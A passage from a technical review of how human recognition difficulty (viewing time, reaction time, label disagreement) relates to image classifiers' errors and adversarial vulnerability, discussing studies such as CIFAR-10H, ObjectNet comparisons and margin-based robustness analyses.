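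Given the spread of these times, the median of 51 answers has a standard error of up to about 100 ms. That is small enough to distinguish an image that takes people 1.3 seconds from one that takes 2 seconds, but too large to rank most ordinary images reliably.

The usual measure of disagreement is label entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of people who chose category k. If all 51 people say "cat", H is 0. If 46 say "cat" and 5 say "dog", it is 0.32, and an even split gives 0.69. Entropy ignores which label is correct, so an image that everyone mislabels also scores 0. Reporting the share of people who chose the official label as well will expose such cases.

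Label entropy gives little information about easy images. Butkus and colleagues found that 36% of the CIFAR-10H images had zero entropy, and Peterson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty came from about 30% of the images. The small differences in entropy among the rest may be accidental. If one click in a hundred is a slip of the mouse, 51 answers will include at least one slip 40% of the time, giving a clear image positive entropy. And 51 identical answers are still compatible with about 6% of people seeing something else.

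Measured disagreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) reports that in CIFAR-10H about 5% of the average image's label probability falls outside its most popular category. The figure was about 20% in a second set of more than 500,000 judgements on the same images, which assigned some probability to every category. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked individuals how probable they thought different labels were, and about 7% of people changed their top choice when they saw an image again. Entropies from different procedures are therefore not on the same scale, though they may still rank images similarly.

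High entropy also has more than one cause. People may disagree about a blurred animal because they can't make it out, and about a seaplane on a lake because it could count as an airplane or a ship. Only the blurred animal is perceptually hard. Asking people how sure they are of what they see, separately from what they would call it, would help tell these cases apart.

### Training on human disagreement

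Peterson and colleagues collected the labels mainly to train networks. A network normally learns from a single correct label per image, but they used the full distribution of human answers, called a soft label. If 80% of people called an image a cat and 20% called it a dog, the targets were 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. The training loss was the cross-entropy −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the fraction of people who chose category k and qₖ is the probability that the network gives to that category. This loss is large when the network gives little probability to answers that many people chose.

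Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs from scratch on 9,000 of the images at a time and tested them on other photographs. On CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 training images, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet-Far, a deliberately distant test where zebras count as horses and ibexes as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. They took this as a sign that human labels help more as the test images move further from the training images. That holds for the gain in percentage points but not for the share of errors removed, which was about 6% on the CIFAR-10 images and 4% on ImageNet-Far.

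The effect on confidence was clearer. Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 29% on the nearer set and 38% on the distant one, and the networks were much less confident when they were wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on ordinary labels and then fine-tuned them. Networks fine-tuned on human labels for individual images predicted new human answers better than those fine-tuned on labels averaged over a whole category, so they were learning about particular images and not just that cats resemble dogs. On a new set of test photographs, human labels gave lower cross-entropy than mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels, for six of the eight designs.

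The paper also says that human labels make networks more robust to adversarial attacks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Under a simple one-step attack, human labels improved accuracy for five of the eight designs. A stronger, multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on human labels, but a less confident network has a lower loss when it is wrong, so this may reflect lower confidence more than resistance to attack.

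*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) also found that training on human disagreement improved calibration more than accuracy. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a small network on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating this ten times. Using the full human distribution instead of the majority vote raised accuracy only from 85.7% to 86.9%, but reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.0 to 1.9 percentage points. Mixup gave the highest accuracy, 88.2%, and the largest gap, 9.8 points. The rank correlation between the network's entropy and human entropy was 0.29 after training on majority votes and 0.39 after training on full distributions, so even a network trained on human disagreement only partly reproduces it on new images. Because all the images came from the same collection, the accuracy results do not test Peterson and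 colleagues' claim about distribution shift.

To test whether human-like uncertainty arises without such training, researchers need to keep the human labels for evaluation. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trains its models only on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and evaluates them on CIFAR-10H.

### Models with a reaction time of their own

An ordinary feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every image, so it has no equivalent of human reaction time. Recurrent networks can provide one because their answer can change from one step to the next.

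Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, trained a recurrent network to output an amount of evidence for each answer at every step. When there is little evidence for any answer, the network's uncertainty ε is high. Their metric is the area under the uncertainty curve,

ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt, from t = 0 to the last step,

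so a network that quickly becomes certain has a short "reaction time". They used no human times in training.

The metric correlated with human reaction times on three tasks. The correlation was 0.31 for judging whether two dots lay on the same object, counting only pairs that did, and also 0.31 for predicting which basket a ball would fall into after bouncing off a set of planks. It was weakest, at 0.19 or about 4% of the variance, for deciding whether a photographed scene was natural or man-made, which is the task closest to object recognition in photographs. In a fourth task, with mazes, the metric increased with the length of the path, as human reaction times do, but not with the number of T-junctions, which also slow people down.

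*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) dealt with human caution by fixing the response time. People saw an image and had to click one of 16 categories at a beep, which sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the image appeared. Their accuracy at each deadline shows how accuracy rises as people take more time (the speed–accuracy trade-off). Fixed deadlines keep response time from depending on image difficulty. When people choose when to respond, they take longer over harder images, so sorting the answers by speed also sorts the images by difficulty. The researchers collected data from 193 people and kept the 148 who gave at least half of their responses within 100 ms of the beep.

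Accuracy rose from near chance at the shortest deadline to as much as 75%. The image stayed on the screen until the person responded, so even the shortest deadline gave people half a second of viewing, but they also had to find the object's button and click it in that time. People can name many objects after a 50 ms flash if they have unlimited time to answer, so limiting response time is very different from limiting viewing time. SATBench also can't supply a difficulty score for single images, because each of its 1,100 images belonged to one block of trials and people saw it at only one deadline.

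Subramanian and colleagues compared these curves with four networks that can give an answer after different amounts of computation. CNet, which passes partial results forward before earlier layers have finished, came closest to the human curves. Human accuracy rose equally gradually at every level of noise and blur, and none of the four networks reproduced this. MSDNet, which can stop at intermediate layers, fitted poorly. A smaller study, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues' *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020), had reported very similar trade-offs for people and MSDNet. But it had only five observers, and the researchers adjusted both the conversion from computation to milliseconds and a 400 ms offset by eye, which makes it easy to line up curves that rise and level off.

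Butkus and colleagues made time part of what the network learns. Their recurrent networks could take up to five steps, and the training loss included a charge for relying on later ones:

loss = classification error + λ × (average step used).

A network trained this way uses extra steps on an image only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for using them. When the researchers covered 20% of each test image, average time rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, although the networks were not trained on covered images. All five steps always run, so this "time" measures how much the answer depends on later processing, not how long the computation takes.

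The time networks spent on an image, averaged over 100 trained networks, correlated with the median human reaction time at ρ = 0.299 across all 10,000 CIFAR-10H images, accounting for about 9% of the variance in ranks. The correlation was 0.258 after controlling for label entropy and 0.213 among the 3,565 images that everyone labelled the same way. It was 0.150 within the fastest 60% of images, partly because reaction times vary less there. Differences between categories may account for some of the overall correlation, since both people and networks were fastest on automobiles and slowest on deer. Computing the correlation within each category would show how much of it reflects differences between individual images.

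### Which measure to use

Reaction time and disagreement give only moderately similar rankings of image difficulty. Butkus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.565 between median reaction time and label entropy in CIFAR-10H. This underestimates the true correlation because both measures are noisy. A measure's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, their expected correlation is at most √(r₁r₂), even if they measure exactly the same thing. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the limit is 0.65. A study that compares difficulty measures should therefore estimate their reliabilities, for example by splitting participants into two random halves.

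Reaction time and entropy also work best on different images. Entropy cannot rank images on which everyone agrees, but reaction times still differ among them. The correlation of 0.213 with network time suggests that some of those differences come from the images. Reaction time becomes less useful on the hardest images. In the scene data that Goetschalckx and colleagues used, human times did not keep rising as the two kinds of scene became harder to tell apart, perhaps because people stop trying and guess.

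It is harder to say how well either measure agrees with minimum viewing time on individual photographs, because CIFAR-10H and the images of Mayo and colleagues do not overlap. A benchmark builder could find out fairly cheaply by collecting viewing times, reaction times and labels for the same few hundred images before choosing a measure for the full set.

| Measure | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
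| Minimum viewing time | Claims about how much exposure people need | Inaccurate screens, and few answers per exposure |
| Reaction time | Ranking images that people nearly always get right | Caution, label search and hand movement |
| Accuracy at a deadline | Comparing people with networks under limited time | Very short deadlines measure clicking speed |
| Label entropy | Large sets, and images near the limit of recognition | Confuses unclear images with unclear categories |

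A few simple design choices remove much of the noise in reaction times. People search far less when they choose between two to four answers on fixed keys than when they choose between ten words around a picture, and practice trials let them learn the keys before the measurements begin. Researchers can also measure each person's search and movement time with a control task, in which people see a category's name and press its key, and then subtract that time.

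## Do models fail on the images people need longer to recognise?

Researchers can test whether models fail on the images people find hard by grouping images by human difficulty score and computing a model's accuracy in each group. They can also compare a model's accuracy on two datasets using images that people find equally hard. In 2023, Mayo and colleagues did both for dozens of image classifiers, using the viewing time people needed to recognise each image as its difficulty score. Accuracy fell steeply as viewing time rose. There are fewer tests of newer models, and the results are mixed.

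### Accuracy by viewing time

If A(d) is a model's accuracy on images with a minimum viewing time of d, the gap between the two datasets at that difficulty is

G(d) = A_ImageNet(d) − A_ObjectNet(d).

If human difficulty alone determined a model's accuracy, G would be zero at every d. If unfamiliar images reduced accuracy by the same amount at every difficulty, G would be positive and constant.

The table gives accuracies for three models from the paper's appendix. ViT-L/16 is a large transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The CLIP model is one of the largest in the study.

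| Model and test images | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4% | 95.5% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 80.3% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 84.9% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16, ObjectNet | 96.6% | 92.5% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 58.6% | 44.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px), ImageNet | 98.1% | 96.9% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 73.9% |
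| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px), ObjectNet | 96.6% | 94.2% | 91.1% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 70.1% |

ResNet-50's gap grows from 14 percentage points on the easiest images to 38 on the hardest, and ViT-L/16's grows from almost zero to 36. CLIP handles the change of dataset unusually well, with a gap that never exceeds 9 points. Human difficulty still affects it much as it affects the other models, and it loses about a quarter of its accuracy between the easiest and hardest images.

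People given 10 seconds in the laboratory were nearly perfect even on the hardest images. Their accuracy is a better comparison than that of the online viewers, whose answers determined the groups. An image enters a group only if most of its online viewers recognised it at that group's exposure time, so the online viewers' accuracy can't be very low.

Some groups are small. Based on the printed percentages, the 250 ms group has about 90 images from each dataset, so the standard error of ResNet-50's gap there is about 7 points. The 24-point increase from the easiest group to the hardest has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

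However, percentage points exaggerate how much the gap widens. A model that gets 95% of the easy images right has little room to show a difference between datasets. The odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), avoid this ceiling. ResNet-50's odds are 4.1 times as high on ImageNet as on ObjectNet for the easiest images and 5.0 times as high for the hardest. A constant odds ratio would therefore produce most of the widening in its percentage-point gap as accuracy falls from the ceiling. For the deeper ResNet-152, the ratio rises from 2.6 to 6.0, so changing datasets does lower its odds more on hard images. A finding that the gap widens with difficulty is more convincing if it holds on both scales.

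### What larger models improved

Mayo and colleagues also compared small and large versions of the same design. The next table shows the smallest and largest standard ResNets they tested, and two sizes of CLIP. "Easiest" means an MVT of 17 ms and "hardest" an MVT of 10 seconds.

| Model | Easiest, ImageNet | Easiest, ObjectNet | Gap | Hardest, ImageNet | Hardest, ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
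| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 76.1% | 18.3 | 49.0% | 20.6% | 28.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.6% | 88.9% | 6.7 | 48.6% | 33.6% | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px) | 98.1% | 96.6% | 1.5 | 73.9% | 70.1% | 3.8 |

Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 more than halves the gap on easy images and increases it by half on hard ones. More training data has a similar effect. Training a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet instead of a fifth of it reduces the gap from 29 points to 14 on the easiest images and increases it from 25 to 38 on the hardest.

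The paper describes most model families as "hardly improving on the hard images", which is true of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy but not of accuracy itself. ResNet-152 scores 10 points higher than ResNet-18 on the hardest ObjectNet images and 24 points higher on the hardest ImageNet images, so the gap grows even though both scores improve. The transformers improved even more, from 10.7% for the smallest to 44.9% for the largest on the hardest ObjectNet images, though the gap still rose from 24 to 36 points. Scaling therefore helped a lot on hard images, which the gaps alone don't show, but it helped more on images like the training set.

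A small gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy can also come from poor performance on ImageNet. On the hardest images, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 has a gap of only 7 points, against 38 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two score almost the same on ObjectNet (27.5% and 27.0%), but the CLIP version gets only 34.5% on ImageNet, where the ordinary version gets 64.7%. By contrast, the small gap of the largest CLIP models is a real improvement, because they match ResNet-152 on the hardest ImageNet images and more than double its score on the hardest ObjectNet images.

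It is less clear that CLIP's training on images and text explains this. Mayo and colleagues fine-tuned every model except CLIP on ImageNet photographs of the 50 test classes, for 90 passes through the data. This may have adapted the other models to ImageNet's style of photograph and widened their gaps. CLIP also learned from different images. A fairer test would fine-tune all the models or none, and compare networks trained on the same photographs with and without captions. The researchers wrote that the reasons for CLIP's scaling pattern were unknown.

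The appendix lists ImageNet's validation set, the source of the ImageNet test images, among the fine-tuning data. The models probably did not learn from the test images, because 90 passes would normally be enough to memorise them, yet ResNet-18 got only half of the hardest ones right. But even using them only to choose between versions of a model would favour ImageNet, so a replication should keep them out of training altogether.

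### Objects in unusual poses

Sorting photographs by viewing time can't show why some take longer to recognise. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied only the objects' pose. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without a background, once upright and then in random rotations. From these they chose 51 upright images, 51 rotated ones that a strong network, EfficientNet, had labelled correctly, and 45 rotated ones that it had mislabelled.

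Twelve people saw the images for 40 ms each, and another twelve saw them for 150 ms each. A flickering checkerboard mask followed each image, and then the participants chose between two names for the object. Afterward they saw the same images with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer. Five image classifiers made the same two-way choices.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
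| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Rotation made no difference to people with unlimited time, but at 40 ms it reduced people's accuracy to about the level of the networks. Chance is 50%, so both were doing badly. The unlimited condition also had no mask, showed the two names alongside the image and was run second, so time may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison between 40 and 150 ms is cleaner, because only the exposure time and the group of people changed.

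This supports the idea that images which take people longer to recognise are also hard for models. But Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors on rotated images overlapped more with one another than with those of people who saw the images for 40 ms. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotations EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on the ones it had got wrong. People's accuracy on the two sets did not differ significantly, even under time pressure. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. People who glimpsed a jellyfish tended to mistake it for a lampshade, but the networks did not.

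So human difficulty predicted that networks would do badly on rotated objects, but not which rotated objects they would miss. The second result is less certain because only four people saw each image at each exposure, too few to measure the difficulty of single images well. Also, on the images EfficientNet had failed, the wrong answer offered was EfficientNet's mistake, which similar networks would be more likely than people to choose. But selecting images that EfficientNet failed can't explain the whole human advantage, because on the rotations it had labelled correctly, people with unlimited time were nearly perfect and the best of the other classifiers scored 82%.

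The researchers also tested seven vision-language models. On rotated objects, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% and GPT-4o scored 84.8%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people with unlimited time. So by 2024, at least one model could recognise rotated objects, which people cannot reliably do in 40 ms. Google had not published enough detail about Gemini's training data to show whether it included many rotated objects.

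### Sorting by machine difficulty instead

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 in both directions. They trained thirteen classifiers on labels from online annotators, using methods designed for data with labelling mistakes. The classifiers were 84.5–90.0% accurate, and the annotators were about 82% accurate.

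When Liu and colleagues sorted images by how long people took to label them, or by the entropy of people's labels, both human and machine accuracy fell as difficulty rose. They also sorted images by machine difficulty, measured either by a classifier's confidence or by how many of the other classifiers got the image right. Machine accuracy rose with both measures, with a fitted slope of 1.00, but human accuracy hardly changed, with slopes of 0.11 for confidence and 0.08 for the other measure.

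These results can both be true if models often fail on images that people find hard but also fail on many others. Suppose that 50 images in 1,000 are hard for people, and that a model fails on half of those and a tenth of the rest. Its error rate is 50% on the hard images and 10% on the others, which looks like a strong effect of human difficulty. But 95 of its 120 errors are on images that people find easy. A test set made up only of the hard images would show a high failure rate but miss those 95 errors.

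The real data are less tidy than this example. The two ways of sorting used different photographs, because the annotation times and entropies came from CIFAR-10H, which covers CIFAR-10's official test images, while the annotators' labels came from CIFAR-10's training images. The annotators also made far more mistakes than the people in CIFAR-10H. If many of those mistakes were careless clicks, they would have occurred on easy and hard images alike and flattened the human slope. Sorting the same images in both directions, with one group of careful labellers setting the difficulty and another supplying the answers, would show how asymmetric the relationship is.

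The slope of 1.00 also gives practitioners a standard to beat. A model's confidence already predicts its errors and requires no extra computation. Human difficulty is worth measuring only if it improves on predictions that already use confidence, or if the test set has to work for models that don't exist yet.

### Images generated to be hard

*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (Huang, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses 36,000 generated images. The researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions of 100 kinds of object at easy, medium and hard levels of ten attributes, such as occlusion, lighting and viewpoint. They then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to turn the descriptions into images. For occlusion, an easy image shows a whole dog, while a hard one might show only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

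All six classifiers did worse on medium images than on easy ones, and worse still on hard ones. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 77% on easy images to 50% on medium and 19% on hard ones. ConvNext, the most accurate on hard images, fell from 88% to 81% and then 39%. The drop depended heavily on which attribute varied. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on hard images was 58% when the object's position varied but only 3% when its size varied. Many of the hard images in the size group contained crowds of tiny objects.

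Huang and colleagues also grouped the images into triplets of one easy, one medium and one hard image. They counted a model's answers as ordered if it never got a harder image right while getting an easier one wrong. Twelve models gave ordered answers on 84–91% of triplets, which the researchers took as a sign that models learn in a structured, human-like way. But lower accuracy on harder images produces ordered answers by itself. If each model's three answers were independent, with the accuracies above, 79% of ResNet-101's triplets and 83% of ConvNext's would still be ordered. Only the excess over these baselines, a few percentage points, is evidence of structure.

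The grades are also an imperfect measure of human difficulty. The researchers asked GPT-4 for images of varying difficulty "for vision models to classify", then had ten people compare pairs and pick the harder image. The scores from these comparisons correlated with the grades at 0.87. People's judgements of which images looked harder therefore largely matched the grades, but the study did not measure whether people recognised the harder images more slowly or less often. The image generator also made mistakes, such as drawing other breeds when asked for an African hunting dog, and sometimes leaving an object in plain view when the description had it hidden. The researchers removed some of these images by hand. An image of the wrong breed counts as a model error whatever the model answers, so if such mistakes are more common for complicated descriptions, they make the hard images look harder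 for models than they are.

### Newer models

The strongest models of 2026 have not been tested on anything close to the full MVT comparison, so the evidence on them comes from other tasks. In several of these tasks, human difficulty still corresponds to something in the model, but not always to its errors.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) used visual search displays in which only a combination of features distinguishes the target. People take longer on this task as the display gets more crowded. With 32 items, GPT-4o performed at chance, while the two frontier models were 98% accurate. Across sixteen kinds of display, the frontier models generated more reasoning tokens, a rough measure of how much work they did, when people took longer to respond (r = 0.73 for GPT-5.5). Human difficulty was therefore associated with failure in GPT-4o but with more effort in the newer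 models, and measuring accuracy alone would miss the second link.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a similar result for VGGT, a model that learns from several views of the same scene. VGGT matched people's accuracy at judging 3D shape. People were 63.0% accurate on the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% accurate on those where it was most confident. They also took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers.

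Model errors still increase with human reaction time on some tasks. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), people counted overlapping shapes accurately but slowly, and vision-language models lost accuracy on the same displays. Giving the shapes different colours made the models significantly more accurate but did not significantly change people's speed or accuracy. The models' difficulty therefore came partly from something other than what slowed people down.

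Models also fail on images that people often recognise. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,813 images whose subject can be seen only in the arrangement of the parts, such as a word formed by the objects in a scene or an animal drawn in typed characters. Eleven vision-language models recognised an average of 18.7% of the subjects, and the best recognised 29.7%. Seven people, who answered a sample of 120 images between them, averaged 66.4%. The models could recognise most of the animals in ordinary photographs, where they averaged 78.4%.

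The gap between people and models varies widely with the type of image. People found 80% of the animals hidden in scenes, while no model found more than about 5%. On animals reduced to sparse black and white patches, the best model scored 88%, above the human average of 71%. Newer model versions were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 scored 22.3% overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%.

The main comparison between people and models favours people in two ways. The researchers screened out images whose subject people could not recognise, which removed about 60% of the candidates for some types, but they did no such screening for models. The models also had to mention the subject in an open description of the image, while people answered a specific question. When Pu and colleagues gave three models the human questionnaire, the models scored 18–30%, against 67% for the two people who had answered the same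 form, so the wording does not explain the difference.

GestaltBench shows that nearly every model can fail on an image most people recognise. It is weaker evidence against the link between viewing time and model failure, because the researchers recorded whether people found the subject but not how long they looked. Someone who needs ten seconds to see the word "Faith" in a park scene has recognised it but found it hard. Viewing times for the same images would show whether the models miss things people see at a glance or only things that take people a while.

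Images that are easy for people but hard for models in general seem to be rare unless someone sets out to make them. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people with newer models on questions about images. People answered 518 items correctly when they knew what to look for and had time to look, and only two of those were missed by at least nine of eleven strong models. Individual models missed as many as 353 items, but mostly different ones. An image that is easy for people may therefore be hard for a particular model but not for models in general.

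### Ruling out other explanations

Models are less accurate on images that people need longer to recognise. This correlation is enough to predict failures as long as whatever produces it is also present in new images, but it doesn't show that models fail because these images need more visual processing. Bad labels, atypical images and gaps in training could each slow people down and cause models to make errors.

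Wrong labels are the easiest problem to check for. If a photograph of a mug is labelled "vase", both people and models will seem to get it wrong, making the image look hard. Mayo and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing classes that people don't confuse and removing mislabelled images. People's near-perfect accuracy in the laboratory at 10 seconds suggests that few bad labels were left, at least among the 200 images in that check. A stricter study would keep only images that everyone labels correctly with unlimited time and test whether model accuracy still falls as the viewing time people need increases.

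Mayo and colleagues found that difficulty also varied considerably between object classes. If people are slow to recognise safety pins and models learn them poorly, a few such classes could produce the overall correlation even if human difficulty and model failure were unrelated within each class. Comparing images only with others of the same class removes this effect.

The researchers describe easy images as good examples of their class, and hard ones as atypical in many different ways and more often affected by occlusion or difficult lighting. They looked for these differences using ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of ImageNet photographs covering 16 factors such as pose, lighting and background, but found no correlation between the factors and minimum viewing time (MVT). For example, pose was the tag on 21% of the images that people recognised at 17 ms and 23% of those that needed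 10 seconds.

This is good evidence that the pose tag doesn't explain viewing times in ordinary photographs. It doesn't contradict the effect of rotation in the study of unusual poses, because ordinary photographs rarely show objects from such angles, such as a violin seen end-on. The data are too sparse to judge the effects of lighting and occlusion, since in every MVT group at most about 1% of images were tagged as dark and fewer than 1% as having a blocking object. Each group's percentages add up to 100, so every image was counted under a single factor, and a dark photograph of a tilted chair might appear only under pose. The tags also describe whole photographs, whereas people saw crops.

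Ratings of how typical each image is of its class would be a better control, provided that they come from people who did not take part in the viewing-time experiment. A researcher could then fit

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS + β₄T + class effect,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, D is human difficulty, S is 1 for ObjectNet and 0 for ImageNet, and T is typicality. The class effect gives each object class its own baseline. If β₁ stays clearly negative, difficulty predicts errors beyond what typicality and class explain. β₃ tests whether the gap between datasets widens with difficulty on the odds scale. Because typicality ratings are noisy, they remove only part of typicality's influence, so a small β₁ that remains is weak evidence.

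Even with a perfect rating, a model may fail on atypical images because they are rare in its training set, regardless of how much processing they need. People's expectations also come from experience. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested people and models on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. After 0.2 seconds of viewing, people counted the legs correctly in 50% of the altered pictures, and many of their wrong answers were the usual number for the animal. With longer viewing, they reached 94%. The vision-language models averaged about 2%. People need longer for these pictures and models fail on them, as the hypothesis predicts, but a strong expectation about how many legs an animal has would explain the models' failure without any limit on their visual processing.

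Mayo and colleagues trained ResNets on different shares of ImageNet. Using all of the data instead of a fifth raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest ImageNet images from 41% to 65%, and narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest images from 46 points to 30. More data therefore reduced the effect of difficulty on familiar kinds of photograph. On ObjectNet, however, the gap grew from 42 points to 53, because the extra data helped more with easy images than with hard ones.

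These experiments changed only the amount of data, so the numbers of common and rare kinds of image increased together. To separate the effects of exposure and processing, researchers would have to train the same network on sets in which every pose, degree of occlusion and lighting condition is equally frequent. If the network still failed more often on the images that people take longer to recognise, rarity in training could not be the reason. Rendered objects like those of Ollikka and colleagues would suit this experiment, because researchers can produce as many views of each object as they need.

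## Does human difficulty predict adversarial vulnerability?

Models seem to withstand stronger adversarial attacks on images that people recognise quickly than on images that take people longer. Both studies that tested this came from the group that measured the viewing times, and neither rules out the simple explanation that the model was unsure about the hard images before the attack. Some attacks also change what people see, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the same answer as a human viewer.

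### Two tests with viewing times

The first test, *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, plotted model accuracy against attack strength ε and measured the area under the curve (AUC). A model that stays accurate as ε grows has a large AUC. The AUC was larger for images that people recognised quickly than for those that took them several seconds. Adversarial defences, which are meant to make models resist attacks, also helped significantly more on easy images than on hard ones.

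In 2023, Mayo and colleagues measured how large an attack each image could withstand. They used a single ResNet-50 that had ordinary training on ImageNet, and retrained only its final layers for the 50 test classes. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where x is the image and J is the network's loss. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss, and taking its sign makes every value move by the same amount, ε. The researchers raised ε in small steps until the network's answer changed. Images with longer MVTs needed much smaller perturbations.

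This result covers only 2,815 of the 4,771 images, those that the network classified correctly and for which the search found a successful ε. The researchers left out another 481 images, about 15% of the 3,296 classified correctly, which had survived every attack in the search range. These may include some of the most robust images. If most of them were easy for people, leaving them out made the relationship look weaker than it is. A replication should keep such images and record their ε as "at least the largest value tried".

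The attack also uses only one gradient step, so it searches along a single line. A smaller perturbation in another direction might cause an error, so the recorded ε is an upper bound on the smallest successful perturbation. An attack that recalculates the gradient after each of many small steps would give a tighter estimate.

Mayo and colleagues also expected that hard images the network had misclassified would need larger perturbations to correct. They corrected 1,114 of 1,475 misclassified images, but the averages were too uncertain to confirm this.

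It is also unclear how closely ε follows human difficulty. The paper's introduction says that ε and two other network measures, which reflect how late in training and how deep in the network an image is recognised, together account for about half of the variance in difficulty. But the result it reports is a classification accuracy, not a share of variance. A regression on the three measures put images into the correct one of three difficulty bins 47.7% of the time. In the paper's separate analysis of ImageNet photographs, about half fell into the shortest of these bins. Unless the researchers balanced the bins for the regression, always guessing the shortest bin might have been about as accurate.

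### Are hard images just low-confidence images?

A linear classifier with two classes shows how low confidence alone could produce the result. It computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The size of the score is called the margin. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer, measured as a straight-line distance, is

smallest perturbation = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

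where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose that this length is 4, and that the margin is 2 for an easy image and 0.4 for a hard one. The easy image then withstands a perturbation of up to 2/4 = 0.5, and the hard one only 0.4/4 = 0.1.

A perturbation one-fifth as large is enough to fool the classifier on the hard image, even though it is equally sensitive to pixel changes in both images. If a logistic function converts the scores to probabilities, the classifier's confidence is 88% on the easy image and 60% on the hard one. The relationship between MVT and ε may therefore reflect only that models are less confident about images people find hard.

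In a deep network, sensitivity to pixel changes can differ from one image to another. For small changes, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is roughly the margin divided by the local slope, which is how fast the margin changes as the pixels change. If the hard image had a margin of 0.4 and a slope of 8 instead of 4, a perturbation of 0.05 would be enough, rather than 0.1. Hard images would then be vulnerable because of their steeper slopes as well as their low confidence.

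Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well vulnerability can be predicted from the margin alone, which is the gap between a network's two highest class scores on the unaltered image. They mostly used adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images so that they resist such perturbations. For each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer and compared its size with the margin. The rank correlation was strong for all but two of the main networks they tested, and as high as 0.86. In most of these networks, then, images with smaller margins were usually easier to attack.

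This makes the low-confidence explanation plausible for the viewing-time result but doesn't establish it, because Mayo and colleagues attacked an ordinary network. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that an image's distance from the boundary between classes may tell us little in a fragile network, where every image lies close to a boundary.

A direct control would be to fit

log εᵢ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢ + β₂ log mᵢ + class effect,

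where εᵢ is the smallest successful perturbation for image i, Dᵢ is its human difficulty, and mᵢ is the network's margin on the clean image. If β₁ stays clearly negative, hard images are easier to attack than the network's confidence predicts. If it is close to zero, viewing time adds nothing to the margin. Researchers could also match easy and hard images with equal margins and compare their ε. Mayo and colleagues report neither control, though they had the images and the network to do both.

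### How starting accuracy affects the area

Another problem with the AUC result is that a model with lower initial accuracy has a smaller area even if an attack removes the same proportion of its correct answers. The table illustrates this using ResNet-50's real clean accuracies on the ObjectNet images that people find easiest and hardest, with a hypothetical decline in which each unit of ε halves the accuracy in both groups.

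| Images | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Average accuracy over the range | Average ÷ starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVT of 17 ms | 80.3% | 40.2% | 20.1% | 45.2% | 0.56 |
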